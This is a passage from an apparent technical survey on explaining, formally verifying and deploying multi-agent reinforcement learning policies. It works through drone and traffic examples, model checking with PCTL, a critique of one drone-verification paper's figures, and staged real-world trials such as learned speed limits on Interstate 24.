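Dropping features that seem unimportant on average is also risky. Veronese and colleagues scrambled one feature at a time in their warehouse rules, found that the positions of other robots mattered least, and suggest that this feature could probably be removed from the description. Removing it may be reasonable for explaining deliveries, but near misses can't be explained without it. The test also changed only the rules, so it does not show what the neural policy depends on.

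Larger trees can copy a policy more closely but are harder to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can trace a single decision through a deep VIPER tree but cannot work through the whole tree. A tree with 1,800 internal nodes has 1,801 endpoints, so reading every path at ten seconds each would take five hours, and the reader would not remember them all. An investigator can use the one path that led to an accident, but an engineer should search the tree by computer for a specific pattern, such as every path that leads to accelerating near a teammate. A model checker can also take trees of this size as input.

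### Summaries of agents that act separately

An operator may care less about each movement than about who does which task, and in what order. This is hard to reconstruct when the agents act separately and have no common clock. Suppose the logs of three drones show these tasks:

| Drone | Tasks in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | Inspect the roof, lift the beam |
| 2 | Clear the path, lift the beam |
| 3 | Deliver a radio |

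Lifting the beam is a joint task, so both the roof inspection and the path clearing came before it. The logs do not show which of those two came first, or when drone 3 delivered the radio. This is a partial order, meaning that the order is known for some pairs of tasks but not for others.

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) draw such an order as a Hasse diagram. Their algorithm creates one node per task, lists the agents that took part, and adds an arrow between consecutive tasks in each agent's log. It then removes arrows that other arrows imply. They prove that the diagram preserves every agent's sequence of tasks in that episode.

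They also use diagrams from many simulated episodes to answer questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it under given conditions, and what happens afterwards. For a "when" question, the algorithm looks for the shortest logical formula that separates the points where the agents completed the task from all others. The answer uses "may" for conditions whose order is uncertain. For the beam, the answer could be that the drones must inspect the roof and clear the path first, and that drone 3 may need to deliver the radio.

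The word "must" is too strong. If the team happened to inspect the roof first in every simulated episode, the formula could include the inspection even if the drones could lift the beam without it. An engineer can check whether the inspection is necessary by preventing it in the simulator.

Boggess and colleagues tested the method in four gridworld environments: search and rescue, foraging, a warehouse, and Pressure Plate. The largest settings had up to 9 agents and 19 tasks. A diagram for nine search-and-rescue agents had 8 nodes, compared with 534 in a baseline that drew a separate graph for each agent. But the diagram covered only one episode while the baseline covered 100, and each of those 100 episodes produced a different diagram. In the largest warehouse setting, the answer to a "when" question listed 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones, so it would be little use to an operator.

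Two user studies compared the method with baselines that combined single-agent explanations. In the first, 20 people answered questions about summaries, averaging 4.25 out of 6 correct with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline. The average gain was 0.96 times the standard deviation of the individual gains. Of seven ratings, including understanding and trust, only completeness was significantly higher with the new summaries.

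The second study had 21 participants, who used answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions to predict the agents' behaviour. The gains over the baseline were 2.16, 2.96 and 2.69 standard deviations, all seven ratings were higher, and response times did not increase. These effects are very large, but the baseline never mentioned uncertain conditions, so some questions were probably hard to answer with it. The participants came from university mailing lists and answered survey questions, so the studies do not show whether an operator would intervene at the right moment.

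### Fluent explanations that people cannot check

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, distil the policy into a decision tree, extract the path for the current state, and ask a language model to explain the action in ordinary language from that path. In a study with 29 participants, the odds of correctly predicting a simulated rescue agent's next action were four times as high with these explanations as with none.

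The participants could not reliably detect false statements in the explanations. Some said in interviews that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy, yet rated it equally helpful or better. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that an explanation is true.

The language models also tended to describe agents as pursuing sensible goals. When an agent was exploring and ignoring rubble, GPT-4 usually explained ambiguous moves as attempts to clear rubble unless it was given the path through the decision tree. It identified the right strategy in 90% of these cases with the path and in none without it. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but an operator still needs to see the decision-tree tests behind the explanation. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that an after-the-fact explanation may not match the policy's decision process.

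### How much each agent contributed

Shapley values, which STAS uses to split rewards, can also show how much each agent contributes to a team's overall results. Suppose three drones complete the following share of missions in simulation:

| Drones flying | Missions completed |
|---|---|
| A | 30% |
| B | 10% |
| C | 0% |
| A and B | 60% |
| A and C | 30% |
| B and C | 10% |
| A, B and C | 90% |

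If the drones join in the order A, B, C, each adds 30 points. Repeating this for all six orders gives:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| **Average** | **50** | **30** | **10** |

The averages add up to 90, the full team's result. Grounding drone C would reduce completed missions by 30 points, so an operator deciding whether to ground it should use that figure rather than its Shapley value of 10. The Shapley value is lower because it also averages over smaller teams to which C adds nothing.

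The result also depends on how the simulator represents an absent drone. A drone that hovers in place can block its teammates, which can't happen if it disappears. The remaining policies may behave oddly in a team smaller than the one they trained in.

Shapley values do not measure fault either. If drone 1 leaves its lane and hits drone 2, the collision could not have happened without both drones, so Shapley values assign half of it to each. An investigator has to compare what each drone did with what it should have done.

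### Attention, saliency and causes

A saliency map marks the inputs to which a policy's output is most sensitive. Engineers can also display a network's attention weights, such as the weight it gives each teammate's message. Chen and colleagues object that such displays highlight parts of the input without showing how the policy uses them.

Saliency maps and attention weights can both point to the wrong input. Suppose a drone brakes whenever an obstacle is within 4 metres. At 2 metres, a small change in distance doesn't change the action, so a saliency map based on small changes gives distance no importance, even though the drone is braking because of it. Now suppose one message has an attention weight of 0.9 and a content value of 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. Their contributions, weight times value, are 0.09 and 0.5, so the message with the lower weight has more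 influence.

A redistributed reward does not show what caused a success either. To find a cause, engineers have to change something and see what follows.

To test whether a teammate's message affects a drone's action, engineers can replace it with one from another recorded mission and run the policy again on the same observation. If the action changes in only 12 of 1,000 tests, the message rarely affects it, even if its attention weight is high. The replacement must fit the other inputs, because a message that contradicts the drone's own sensors may cause a reaction that never occurs in flight. If two messages carry the same warning, engineers must also replace both together, since replacing either one alone may have no effect.

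To test a redistributed reward, engineers can restart the simulator just before the action that received the credit. The earlier reward model gave 18 points for a close pass. To check this, they can run 1,000 missions with the close pass and 1,000 with a wider one, using the same gusts and message losses. If about 90% succeed either way, the close pass made little difference and the 18 points were not justified. This result helps explain a real accident only if the simulator reproduces the conditions that mattered.

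### Explaining a choice that rests on a norm

A distilled decision tree shows when a traffic controller gives the side road a green light, but not that the designers wanted to limit the longest wait. That norm influenced the policy through the training reward and may not appear in any of the tree's tests. Norms are easier to see if the policy receives the state of a rule monitor as an input. For example, the tree can then test whether a low-battery restriction applies, and the explanation can name that rule.

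When a decision is based on a norm, an operator needs to know which rule applied, which facts triggered it, and which actions it excluded. A normative supervisor can produce this information from its logical derivation.

A fairness weight needs a comparison with the rejected option. Take the earlier signal plan that saves sixty drivers 5 seconds each but makes one driver wait 240 seconds longer. Suppose that driver already has the longest wait, and the controller minimises total waiting time plus $w$ times the longest wait. The plan changes this score by

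$$-300 + 240 + 240w = -60 + 240w.$$

The controller accepts the plan if the fairness weight $w$ is below 0.25 and rejects it if $w$ is above 0.25. If $w$ is 0.3, a useful explanation would be: "The controller rejected a plan that would have saved 60 seconds in total, because it would have added 240 seconds to the longest wait. It would have accepted the plan with a fairness weight below 0.25."

This explanation is exact only if the controller calculates the score when it chooses. A neural policy trained on the same score may not calculate it. Designers can train a separate critic for each objective and report both estimates for the chosen and rejected actions, but these estimates predict outcomes and don't show how the policy made its decision. Retraining the policy with a weight of 0.2, preferably several times with different seeds, would test whether the weight affected the choice.

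The explanation should also include who set the weight and when. A driver who objects to the wait may accept the arithmetic but dispute the weight of 0.3, and would then need to know who can change it.

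## Proving properties of the trained policies

Tests and most explanations rely on a sample of what the team does. A proof covers every case in a mathematical model, including cases that never came up in testing, but the model may leave out something that matters on real equipment.

### One decision, a whole run or a simplified model

Engineers can try to prove properties of a single output of one network, of the policies and their environment running together over time, or of a simpler model that replaces either. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the tools for single outputs as the most mature.

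A single-decision property consists of a set of inputs and a forbidden output. For example, when an obstacle is straight ahead, the network must not output "forward", even if sensor noise shifts each reading by up to 10 centimetres. Some tools search for an input that breaks the rule. If they find one, the engineer has a concrete failure to study. In the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

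Other tools calculate a range that contains every possible output. Suppose a network turns away whenever a margin is positive, and the margin is $0.5 + h_1 - h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ both equal the same sensor reading between 0 and 1. The true margin is always 0.5. A calculation that tracks the range of each value separately doesn't account for $h_1$ and $h_2$ being equal, so it gives a margin between −0.5 and 1.5, which can't prove that the network always turns away. If the tool splits the reading into four equal ranges and repeats the calculation for each, the margin lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and the proof succeeds. Splitting each of the 14 numbers that a drone observes into four ranges would produce $4^{14}$, or about 268 million, cases.

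A third group of tools maps the inputs that lead to a forbidden output, so engineers know where to retrain. On one aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while the approximate method RF-ProVe found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

None of these results covers what happens after the policies choose their actions. A drone may brake correctly at every step and still hit a wall because it was already flying too fast. To check whole runs, a tool can start from a set of states and calculate all the states the team could reach at each later step. These calculations are approximate, and their errors compound. If each step widens the calculated range by an extra 2%, the range after 200 steps is about 52 times as wide as it should be. This is one reason researchers often use simplified models with a finite number of states.

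### PCTL and the chain that a policy induces

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) combines a property with the probability it must have. Two formulas for the drone task are

$$P_{\le 0.01}[\lozenge^{\le 200}\, collision]$$

$$P_{\ge 0.5}[\neg collision \;\mathcal{U}^{\le 200}\, done]$$

The symbol $\lozenge$ means "eventually" and $\mathcal{U}$ means "until". The first formula allows a collision within 200 steps in at most 1% of missions. The second requires the team to capture all the targets within 200 steps, without colliding first, in at least half of its missions. A team that never takes off satisfies the first formula but not the second.

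An LTL formula is true or false for one run, whereas a PCTL formula is true or false for a state, because it refers to probabilities over all the runs that start there.

To calculate that probability, a model checker needs the environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the available actions in each state and the probability of each next state. Once a trained policy fixes the action in every state, only the probabilities remain. The result is a Markov chain, known as the policy's induced chain. Here is a small invented one for two drones:

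| From | To apart | To close | To collided | To finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Close | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Let $p_A$ and $p_C$ be the probabilities of an eventual collision when the drones are apart and close. Then

$$p_A = 0.90\,p_A + 0.02\,p_C, \qquad p_C = 0.95\,p_A + 0.05.$$

The solution is $p_A = 1.23\%$ and $p_C = 6.17\%$, so a team that starts apart exceeds the 1% limit. This result depends on an estimate that close encounters end in a collision 5% of the time. If they did so 4% of the time, $p_A$ would be 0.99% and the team would pass.

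Simulation estimates the probability of an event such as a collision from sampled runs, whereas a model checker computes it over the whole Markov chain with only a small numerical error, as *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains. A model checker can also compute the lowest collision probability that any policy could achieve. If that minimum is 2%, no policy can meet a 1% limit in that model, however it is trained.

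### Asking the network for its action in every state

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects trained networks to Storm, a widely used model checker. It starts from the initial state, gets the network's action, adds the states that this action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. It works with any network architecture because it needs only the chosen actions.

In one test, an agent had to avoid two obstacles on a 10-by-10 grid. The full decision process had 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. The induced chain had 29 million. The tool took 52 minutes to build it, and Storm took under 4 minutes to check it. On a 12-by-12 grid, the tool built the chain but the check failed.

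The chain for the smaller grid had exactly 1,000,000 states ($100^3$), or 100 positions for each of three objects. A fourth object would multiply the total by 100. The same growth makes central shields hard to compute.

Fixing the policy reduces the number of reachable states much more when the agent controls most of what changes. In a taxi task, the trained policy could reach only 252 of 8,576 states.

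The tool can also model a coarse sensor. If the taxi's gauge cannot distinguish fuel levels 8, 9 and 10, the model allows every action the policy would take at any of those levels. The model checker then calculates the best and worst cases.

Researchers have since used the tool to check policies for maintaining a network of bridges (*COOL-MC*, 2026) and for treating sepsis (*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, 2026). The sepsis paper warns that policies verified on its model may not transfer directly to real clinical settings.

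### Agents that take turns

Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, extended the tool to several agents by adding a variable that records whose turn it is. In each state, a wrapper queries that agent's network. The separate policies then act as one joint policy, which induces a single Markov chain.

Three agents collecting coins on a 4-by-4 grid had a 36% probability of colliding. Their chain had 199 states and took 47 seconds to check. The check of a full battle between two agents in a *Pokémon* game did not finish within 24 hours. Gross could check the end of a battle, with 6,720 states, in under 7 minutes, but memory ran out on the full decision process for the same situation, at 31.5 million states.

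The method has limits for a drone team. It assumes that each agent acts on the full current state, although Gross describes an extension to partial observations as straightforward. If a policy is random, the tool checks only its most likely action. For a drone that goes left with probability 0.51 and right with probability 0.49, the proof would not cover going right. Operators would therefore have to make the deployed drone always go left for the proof to apply.

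Drones also move simultaneously. A turn-based model can represent this by collecting all the choices before moving any drone, but drones that choose later must not see the earlier choices.

### Verifying a plan before training

Model checking can also come before learning. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, Riley (2022) builds an abstract model of the task, uses a model checker to find high-level plans that meet the requirements, and then trains the agents within those plans. The test tasks were simulated, and in one, robots had to patrol a building while avoiding radiation.

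Suppose robots need six passages between rooms, and each passage can use a short route with a 2% risk of damage or a long route with a 0.1% risk. The limit for the mission is 5%. With two short passages, the risk is

$$1 - 0.98^2 \times 0.999^4 = 4.3\%,$$

and with three it is 6.2%. The verified plan therefore allows two short passages, and the robots learn how to move within each room.

The abstract model is much smaller because it leaves out the details of movement, and the agents don't have to discover the dangerous routes by failing. But the guarantee depends on the model's risk estimates being accurate. If the short route actually has a 3% risk, the same plan has a 6.3% risk of damage even when the robots follow it perfectly. Riley added one method for reusing earlier learning when the first model turns out to be inaccurate, and another for adapting the constraints when the environment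 changes.

### Why memory and teammates remain hard

A drone with a recurrent network chooses its action from its latest observation and a hidden state, which is a list of numbers that summarises its history. Marzari and colleagues point out that a proof must cover every hidden state that some real history could produce. Nobody has a practical way to identify exactly those states. If the proof covers a wider set, the verification tool may report a failure from a hidden state the drone could never reach. If the proof covers only the hidden states seen in testing, it may miss a real failure.

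For cooperating teams, Marzari and colleagues propose checking each agent separately and calling the team unsafe if any agent can violate the property. This avoids the joint state space, but they do not establish when separate checks guarantee the team's safety. Separate checks are not enough when two drones meet head-on, because a rule about one drone's output cannot specify which combinations of swerves cause a collision.

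Finite-state models avoid part of the memory problem by replacing the hidden state with a few variables. Farooq and Iqbal do this for the drone team, whose policies have memory. Their work, accepted for the 2026 robotics conference IROS, is a useful test of how much can be proved about a learned team.

### From drone networks to a model checker

Farooq and Iqbal check the neural policies indirectly, by first training a decision tree to imitate each drone's policy, using 100,000 recorded choices from 1,000 episodes. Trees that used only the 14 numbers a drone observes matched the networks' choices in 78.2% of held-out samples.

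The researchers then designed 50 features. Spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised agreement to 89.4%. Communication features raised it to 94.7%, and task features, such as the time remaining, to 97.9%. These trees had up to 15 levels of tests. With 20 levels, agreement was 98.3%, but verification took 71% longer.

A program translates the trees into the language of PRISM, another probabilistic model checker. Every test in a tree must use whole numbers stored in the model. For example, "distance at most 3.5 cells" becomes "squared distance at most 12", which is equivalent on a grid. For features that depend on history, the model stores the last five actions and a running total of recent reward. This is much less memory than a recurrent network can have.

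The model also allows for errors in the trees. If a branch of the tree predicts the network's action correctly in 94% of held-out cases, the modelled drone takes that action with probability 0.94 and otherwise picks another at random. Real disagreements may be less random, since a network might turn the wrong way every time it reaches a certain corner rather than in 6% of cases.

The form of the messages affected how easy the policies were to verify. The main policies use a fixed set of 128 symbols. Two alternatives that send continuous values completed a similar share of missions, but their trees reached only 86.3% and 84.7% agreement, and verification took about three hours instead of 52 minutes. Teams that need to verify their policies may therefore benefit from discrete messages, at least with this type of model checker.

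### Checking pairs and adding up the risks

A model of all five drones would be too large, so Farooq and Iqbal check one pair at a time. A collision always involves at least two drones, which allows them to use the union bound:

$$P(\text{any collision}) \le \sum_{i<j} P(\text{drones } i \text{ and } j \text{ collide}).$$

If each of the ten pairs has a collision probability of 0.03%, the probability of any collision in the team is at most 0.3%. This bound holds even if collisions between different pairs tend to happen together. It becomes less useful as the team grows. For example, ten drones form 45 pairs, so the same risk per pair would give a bound of 1.35%.

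The other drones still affect each pair, for example by sending messages, so Farooq and Iqbal represent them with statistics from another 1,000 episodes. They sort each drone's situation into one of 48 types by its region of the grid, number of neighbours and distance to them, and measure how drones move in each type, though four types never occurred. The union bound is sound, but the probabilities used in it are estimates.

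In the five-drone model, 16 of 18 properties met their thresholds, according to Farooq and Iqbal. They also simulated the original neural policies to check six of the properties:

| Property | Threshold | Tree model | Neural policies, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A collision occurs | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their separation | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
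| Deadlock occurs | at most 2% | 0.8% | – |
| The team always stays connected | at least 90% | 94.3% | – |
| The team captures at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team captures all targets in 200 steps | at least 50% | **43.8%** | 48.2% |
| Drones coordinate a capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| Drones take on different roles | at least 75% | **68.8%** | – |

Bold marks the two failed properties. Verification took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five, and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven.

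### Whether the result covers the neural networks

If operators deploy the neural networks, a proof about the trees needs a further step. Farooq and Iqbal prove that if a tree and its network disagree in a share $\varepsilon$ of states, then over $H$ steps

$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon = 0.003 + 200 \times 0.021 = 4.203.$$

The upper bound on the probability assumes that any disagreement could cause a collision. The bound is at least 1, so it holds for every policy and gives no information about this one, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge.

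The bound also accounts for only one tree. If each of five trees independently differs from its network in 2.1% of states, at least one differs in about 10% of the team's steps, and the added term rises to about 20. For the bound to guarantee a collision probability below 1%, the trees would have to match their networks in about 99.9993% of states.

Most disagreements are probably harmless, since only 7% occurred within two cells of another drone. But the five drones together make 1,000 choices in a full mission, so about 1.5 disagreements per mission still occur near another drone. Farooq and Iqbal do not report what share of all states are this close. If it is 1%, the trees are wrong in about 15% of them.

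The evidence about the neural policies therefore comes from simulation. A collision rate of 0.2% in 10,000 episodes means about 20 collisions, which puts the true rate between about 0.12% and 0.31%, at 95% confidence. These episodes are enough to show, without any trees, that the simulated rate is below 1%.

Farooq and Iqbal write that the safety differences between the trees and the networks are all within 95% confidence intervals, but in their own figures the difference for separation, for example, is 0.6 percentage points, which is outside the interval of ±0.29. The trees did slightly worse than the networks on all six properties, so the model erred on the cautious side here, but it might not for another team.

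### Figures that do not fit together

Farooq and Iqbal estimate that the statistics for neighbouring drones could change each pair's collision probability by up to 0.08 percentage points. Over the 21 pairs in a team of seven, that adds up to as much as 1.68 points, which alone exceeds the 1% threshold. Added to the calculated 0.41%, it gives 2.09%, so their estimate does not support their conclusion that the total stays well below the threshold. Even for five drones, the total could reach 0.3% + 0.8% = 1.1%.

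This may overstate the problem. The figure of 0.08 comes from a test in which the researchers halved the calibration data and measured the change in the collision result for the whole team. If so, multiplying it by the number of pairs is a mistake. But one such test does not set an upper limit on the error, so the paper does not establish a worst case below 1%.

The success rates also conflict. Farooq and Iqbal report that the policies succeed in 73.8% of missions, and the reward defines success as capturing all the targets. But in their simulation, the neural policies captured all the targets in only 48.2% of episodes. Farooq and Iqbal don't explain the difference.

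Two of the 18 properties describe the same event. One requires the team to capture at least three targets with a probability of 70%, and the other requires capturing all targets within 200 steps with a probability of 50%. There are only three targets and every episode ends by step 200, so a team that fails the second property must also fail the first. The paper counts only one of these failures. By the paper's own figures, at most 15 of the 18 properties hold.

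The size of the model is also puzzling. Each pair's model reportedly has about 160,000 reachable states, which is the number of ways to place two drones on 400 cells. Since the drones can start anywhere, their positions alone account for all of these states, so the count can't include messages, captured targets or the step counter. The paper's formula for running time also predicts 404 minutes for five drones, not the reported 52. Independent researchers would need the code to check which figures are right.

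### Where the 1% threshold comes from

Farooq and Iqbal attribute their 1% threshold to the 1983 edition of a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular, which they say specifies a probability below 1% for loss of separation in drone operations. The circular is *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (1983), and the FAA's own summary describes it as advice to pilots about the hazards of midair collisions and better ways to scan the sky.

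The current edition, the FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), contains no such threshold. Its one paragraph on unmanned aircraft tells pilots to watch for them, and the circular states that it is not mandatory. The 1% threshold is best treated as the researchers' own choice.

Even if the claimed standard were real, it would not help the drone team, because the team would exceed its 1% limit on loss of separation. Loss of separation covers more than collisions, and in the tree model it happens in 2.8% of missions.

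An operator should set the limit based on the expected number of missions. At a collision probability of 0.3% per mission, a fleet that flies 100 missions a day would average one collision about every three days.

### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Farooq and Iqbal propose two ways to strengthen the guarantee, but have not carried out either. One is to use interval Markov chains, which give each transition a range of probabilities. The model checker then finds the highest collision probability possible within those ranges. In the small chain above, if 4–5% of close encounters end in a collision, the collision probability lies between 0.99% and 1.23%, so the team has not been shown to meet the 1% limit. A single estimate of 4% would have let it pass. The model checker Storm already supports interval models, which Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) cover in their guide to it, *Probabilistic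 Model Checking Taken by Storm*.

Farooq and Iqbal expect the ranges to be 0.03 to 0.05 wide and the verified collision bound to rise from 0.3% to about 0.8%. This seems optimistic because the typical situation type has 87 samples. At the 99% confidence level they propose, a sample of that size gives a range about 0.06 wide for an event that never occurred and about 0.28 wide for one that occurred half the time.

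Overall confidence also falls when a model uses many ranges. If each of 44 situation types had just one independent 99% range, there would be a 36% chance that at least one of them missed the true value. Engineers would need a higher confidence level for each range, which would require wider ranges or more data. These changes would still not account for the disagreement between the trees and the networks.

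### Promises between drones

The other proposal replaces the statistics about neighbours with assume-guarantee contracts. These contracts include probabilities, unlike the promises about allowed actions used by the shields described earlier. In Farooq and Iqbal's example, the contract requires a drone to send an "avoid" message with at least 90% probability when another drone is within 3 cells.

Suppose an encounter ends in a collision 0.1% of the time after a warning and 2% of the time without one. If the sender keeps its promise, the risk per encounter is at most

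$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.29\%.$$

Engineers must prove separately that the sender meets its guarantee. If it sends the message only 80% of the time, the risk is 0.48%. With this approach, engineers can retrain one drone without rechecking the others, as long as the retrained drone still meets its guarantees. It is hard to find guarantees that are strong enough to be useful and that a trained network meets.

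### Proving that a learned barrier function works

A barrier function can prove that a policy stays safe indefinitely without listing every run. But if the function is a learned network, engineers must first prove that it meets the barrier conditions. Under the sign convention used for DGPPO, $B$ must be positive in every unsafe state and at most zero in every possible starting state of the team. From every state $x$ with $B(x) \le 0$, the policy's action must also lead to a next state $x'$ with $B(x') \le 0.7\,B(x)$.

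The last condition is the hardest to prove because it involves the barrier network, the policy network and the model of how the drones move. A verifier can check it by searching for a counterexample, using the same methods it would use to check a single decision.

Another method is to check a grid of states and bound how much $B(x') - 0.7\,B(x)$ can change between them. Suppose it changes by at most 2 per unit change in the state, and every state is within 0.05 units of a checked point. It then differs by at most 0.1 from its value at the nearest checked point, so if it is −0.1 or lower at every checked point, it is at most zero everywhere.

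Four numbers describe the relative position and velocity of two drones in a plane. The grid needs points 0.05 apart in each dimension, so if each number covers a range of 10 units, it has $200^4$ = 1.6 billion points. A grid with the same spacing for the positions and velocities of all five drones would have about $10^{46}$ points. Functions that depend only on nearby agents are attractive because they have fewer inputs, although several neighbours may still be in range at once.

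Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates shift the burden of verification instead of removing it. They also mention methods that give only high confidence in a certificate, which need less computation but can miss a rare violation.

### What each proof assumes about the environment

| Proof | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A single network output | Real sensor errors stay within the stated range |
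| Reachable states over time | The motion model is right, and disturbances stay within known limits |
| A policy's induced Markov chain | The listed states and probabilities are correct |
| An abstract plan before training | The simplified map and its risks match the real task |
| Pairs of distilled trees | The grid has no wind or lost messages, drones start at random positions, and neighbours behave as they did in the calibration episodes |
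| An interval Markov chain | The true probabilities lie within the ranges |
| A barrier function | The motion model holds, and teammates act as the proof expects |

Even a small departure from these assumptions can change a verdict. Farooq and Iqbal's result applies to drones that start at uniformly random positions. Suppose the team instead starts in a tight cluster in one mission out of ten, and 10% of those missions end in a collision. The overall collision probability would then be

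$$0.9 \times 0.3\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 1.27\%,$$

which breaks the limit.

Farooq and Iqbal say that engineers can rerun the model checker with different starting positions without training new trees. That would update the probabilities in the model, but Farooq and Iqbal measured the 97.9% agreement between the trees and the networks on episodes with the original starting positions. Engineers would also have to measure the agreement when the drones start close together.

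## Putting the team into service

Proofs, tests and simulations all depend on assumptions about the real environment, and engineers can check those assumptions only by connecting the team to real equipment. They do this in stages, giving the team more control as the evidence improves.

### Six stages of release

| Stage | What the team controls | Evidence for moving on | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
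| Simulation | A simulated plant | Failure rates below the limit on fresh episodes, with the safety filter on and off | A failure that nobody can explain |
| Hardware in the loop | A simulated plant, through the real processors and radios | Decisions arrive on time under the heaviest load | Missed deadlines, or actions that differ from the simulation |
| Shadow running | Nothing, while the existing controller acts | Weeks of live data that include busy periods and faults; experts accept the team's proposals | Proposals that break a rule; frequent unfamiliar observations |
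| Advice | Nothing directly, because a person approves each proposal | Operators reject few proposals as unsafe and catch deliberate mistakes | Operators approve the deliberate mistakes |
| Limited authority | Some sites, hours or actions | Violations and early signs of harm are no worse than under the old controller | A serious violation, or frequent fallbacks |
| Full authority | The whole system, within its approved limits | Continued monitoring | A change in the policies, equipment or surroundings |

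Shadow running shows what the team would propose, but not what would happen if its proposals were carried out. For example, if the existing signal controller leaves a queue that the learned controller would have cleared, the learned controller's later inputs still include that queue. Project Bluebird, a British air traffic project, addresses this with a digital copy of the airspace. Aerospace America describes trials in which an agent instructs digital aircraft while human controllers direct the real ones, so that researchers can compare the two. The comparison depends on how well the digital aircraft imitate real ones.

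The project also assesses its agents the way it would assess people. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a framework that adapts the basic course for trainee controllers, developed over a year of workshops with controllers and instructors. Instructors can notice bad habits that a score doesn't show. But while a trainee who passes a set of exercises will probably handle similar ones sensibly, it is much less safe to assume this of a neural policy.

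### Learned speed limits on Interstate 24

One learned team has gone from simulation to full control on a public road. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 controllers that set the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. Every 30 seconds, each controller reads the average speed and density of nearby traffic and the limit its downstream neighbour is about to post, then chooses a limit between 30 and 70 miles per hour.

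The researchers trained one shared policy with MAPPO, using eight agents on a simulated 7-mile road, and then tested it with 34 agents on a simulated 17-mile road. From January 2024, the policy read live data without controlling the speed-limit signs. It took control of them on 8 March and made about 34 million decisions in the next six months. Each new software version runs on live data for about a month and then must pass an acceptance test with the state's traffic software. The release process has no stage in which the policy only recommends speed limits for a person to approve, and a person could hardly approve 67 of them every 30 seconds.

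Fixed rules correct the policy's choices. For example, when traffic is slowing, the limit may drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next. Excluding signs with a lower legal maximum, the policy's choice was left unchanged in 98.4% of westbound decisions. The figure was 86.5% in the eastbound peak hour, so the rules changed more choices when traffic was heavy. Both figures count a choice as the policy's own even if a mask had already removed the action it preferred.

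As a baseline, the researchers ran the previous rule-based controller on the same data without letting it control the signs. Over 15 weekday mornings, the learned team warned 88.6% of drivers who were about to meet traffic slower than 30 mph, compared with 74.4% for the old controller. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6% for the learned team and 1.7% for the old controller. The learned team responded to unexpected congestion in less than a minute on average, while the old controller took 2.15 minutes.

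This is good evidence that a team trained in simulation can work on a real road. However, the signs only advise or instruct drivers, who still do the braking. An equally long trial of learned controllers that steer vehicles would be much riskier.

### An energy plant and an air traffic trial

Two other trials left the simulator with less success. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compares a learned controller with a rule-based one at an industrial energy plant. It is a single agent, but the results show how an advantage can disappear on real equipment:

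| Measure | Rules, 90 simulated days | Learned, 90 simulated days | Rules, 3 real days | Learned, 3 real days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | **7.2** | **8.3** | 8.6 |
| Supply error (kelvin) | 1.1 | **0.9** | **1.1** | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | **72.1%** | **74.7%** | 72.4% |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | **242.3** | 279.6 | **275.8** |
| Total reward | −1,839 | **−1,345** | **−95** | −297 |

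Although the simulator was calibrated to the plant, the learned controller had lower costs than the baseline in simulation but slightly higher costs on the plant, where its supply error was more than three times the baseline's. Three days are too few to estimate the difference over a year, but they show that 90 good days in a simulator did not justify giving the controller full authority.

In air traffic control, Project Bluebird's agents failed their first live assessment. According to an account published by CANSO, an association of air navigation service providers, the cause was insufficient processing power, not the agents' method. The project planned to speed up the code and try again. If processing power was the cause, a hardware test at full load could have revealed the problem earlier. The assessment concerned AI agents in general, not necessarily ones trained by reinforcement learning.

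Field trials of learned teams are still rare. The indoor drone flights described earlier used at most six aircraft, and most work on power grids and traffic signals remains in simulators. Power-grid researchers have competed in a series of simulator contests, Learning to Run a Power Network, since 2019. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still calls the gap between the test cases and real grids a significant challenge. Grid operators in France, Britain and Germany helped build the benchmark *RL2Grid* (2025), which adds their safety constraints to the tasks but also runs in simulation. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) reports how many simulated steps its controller survives and how quickly it decides.

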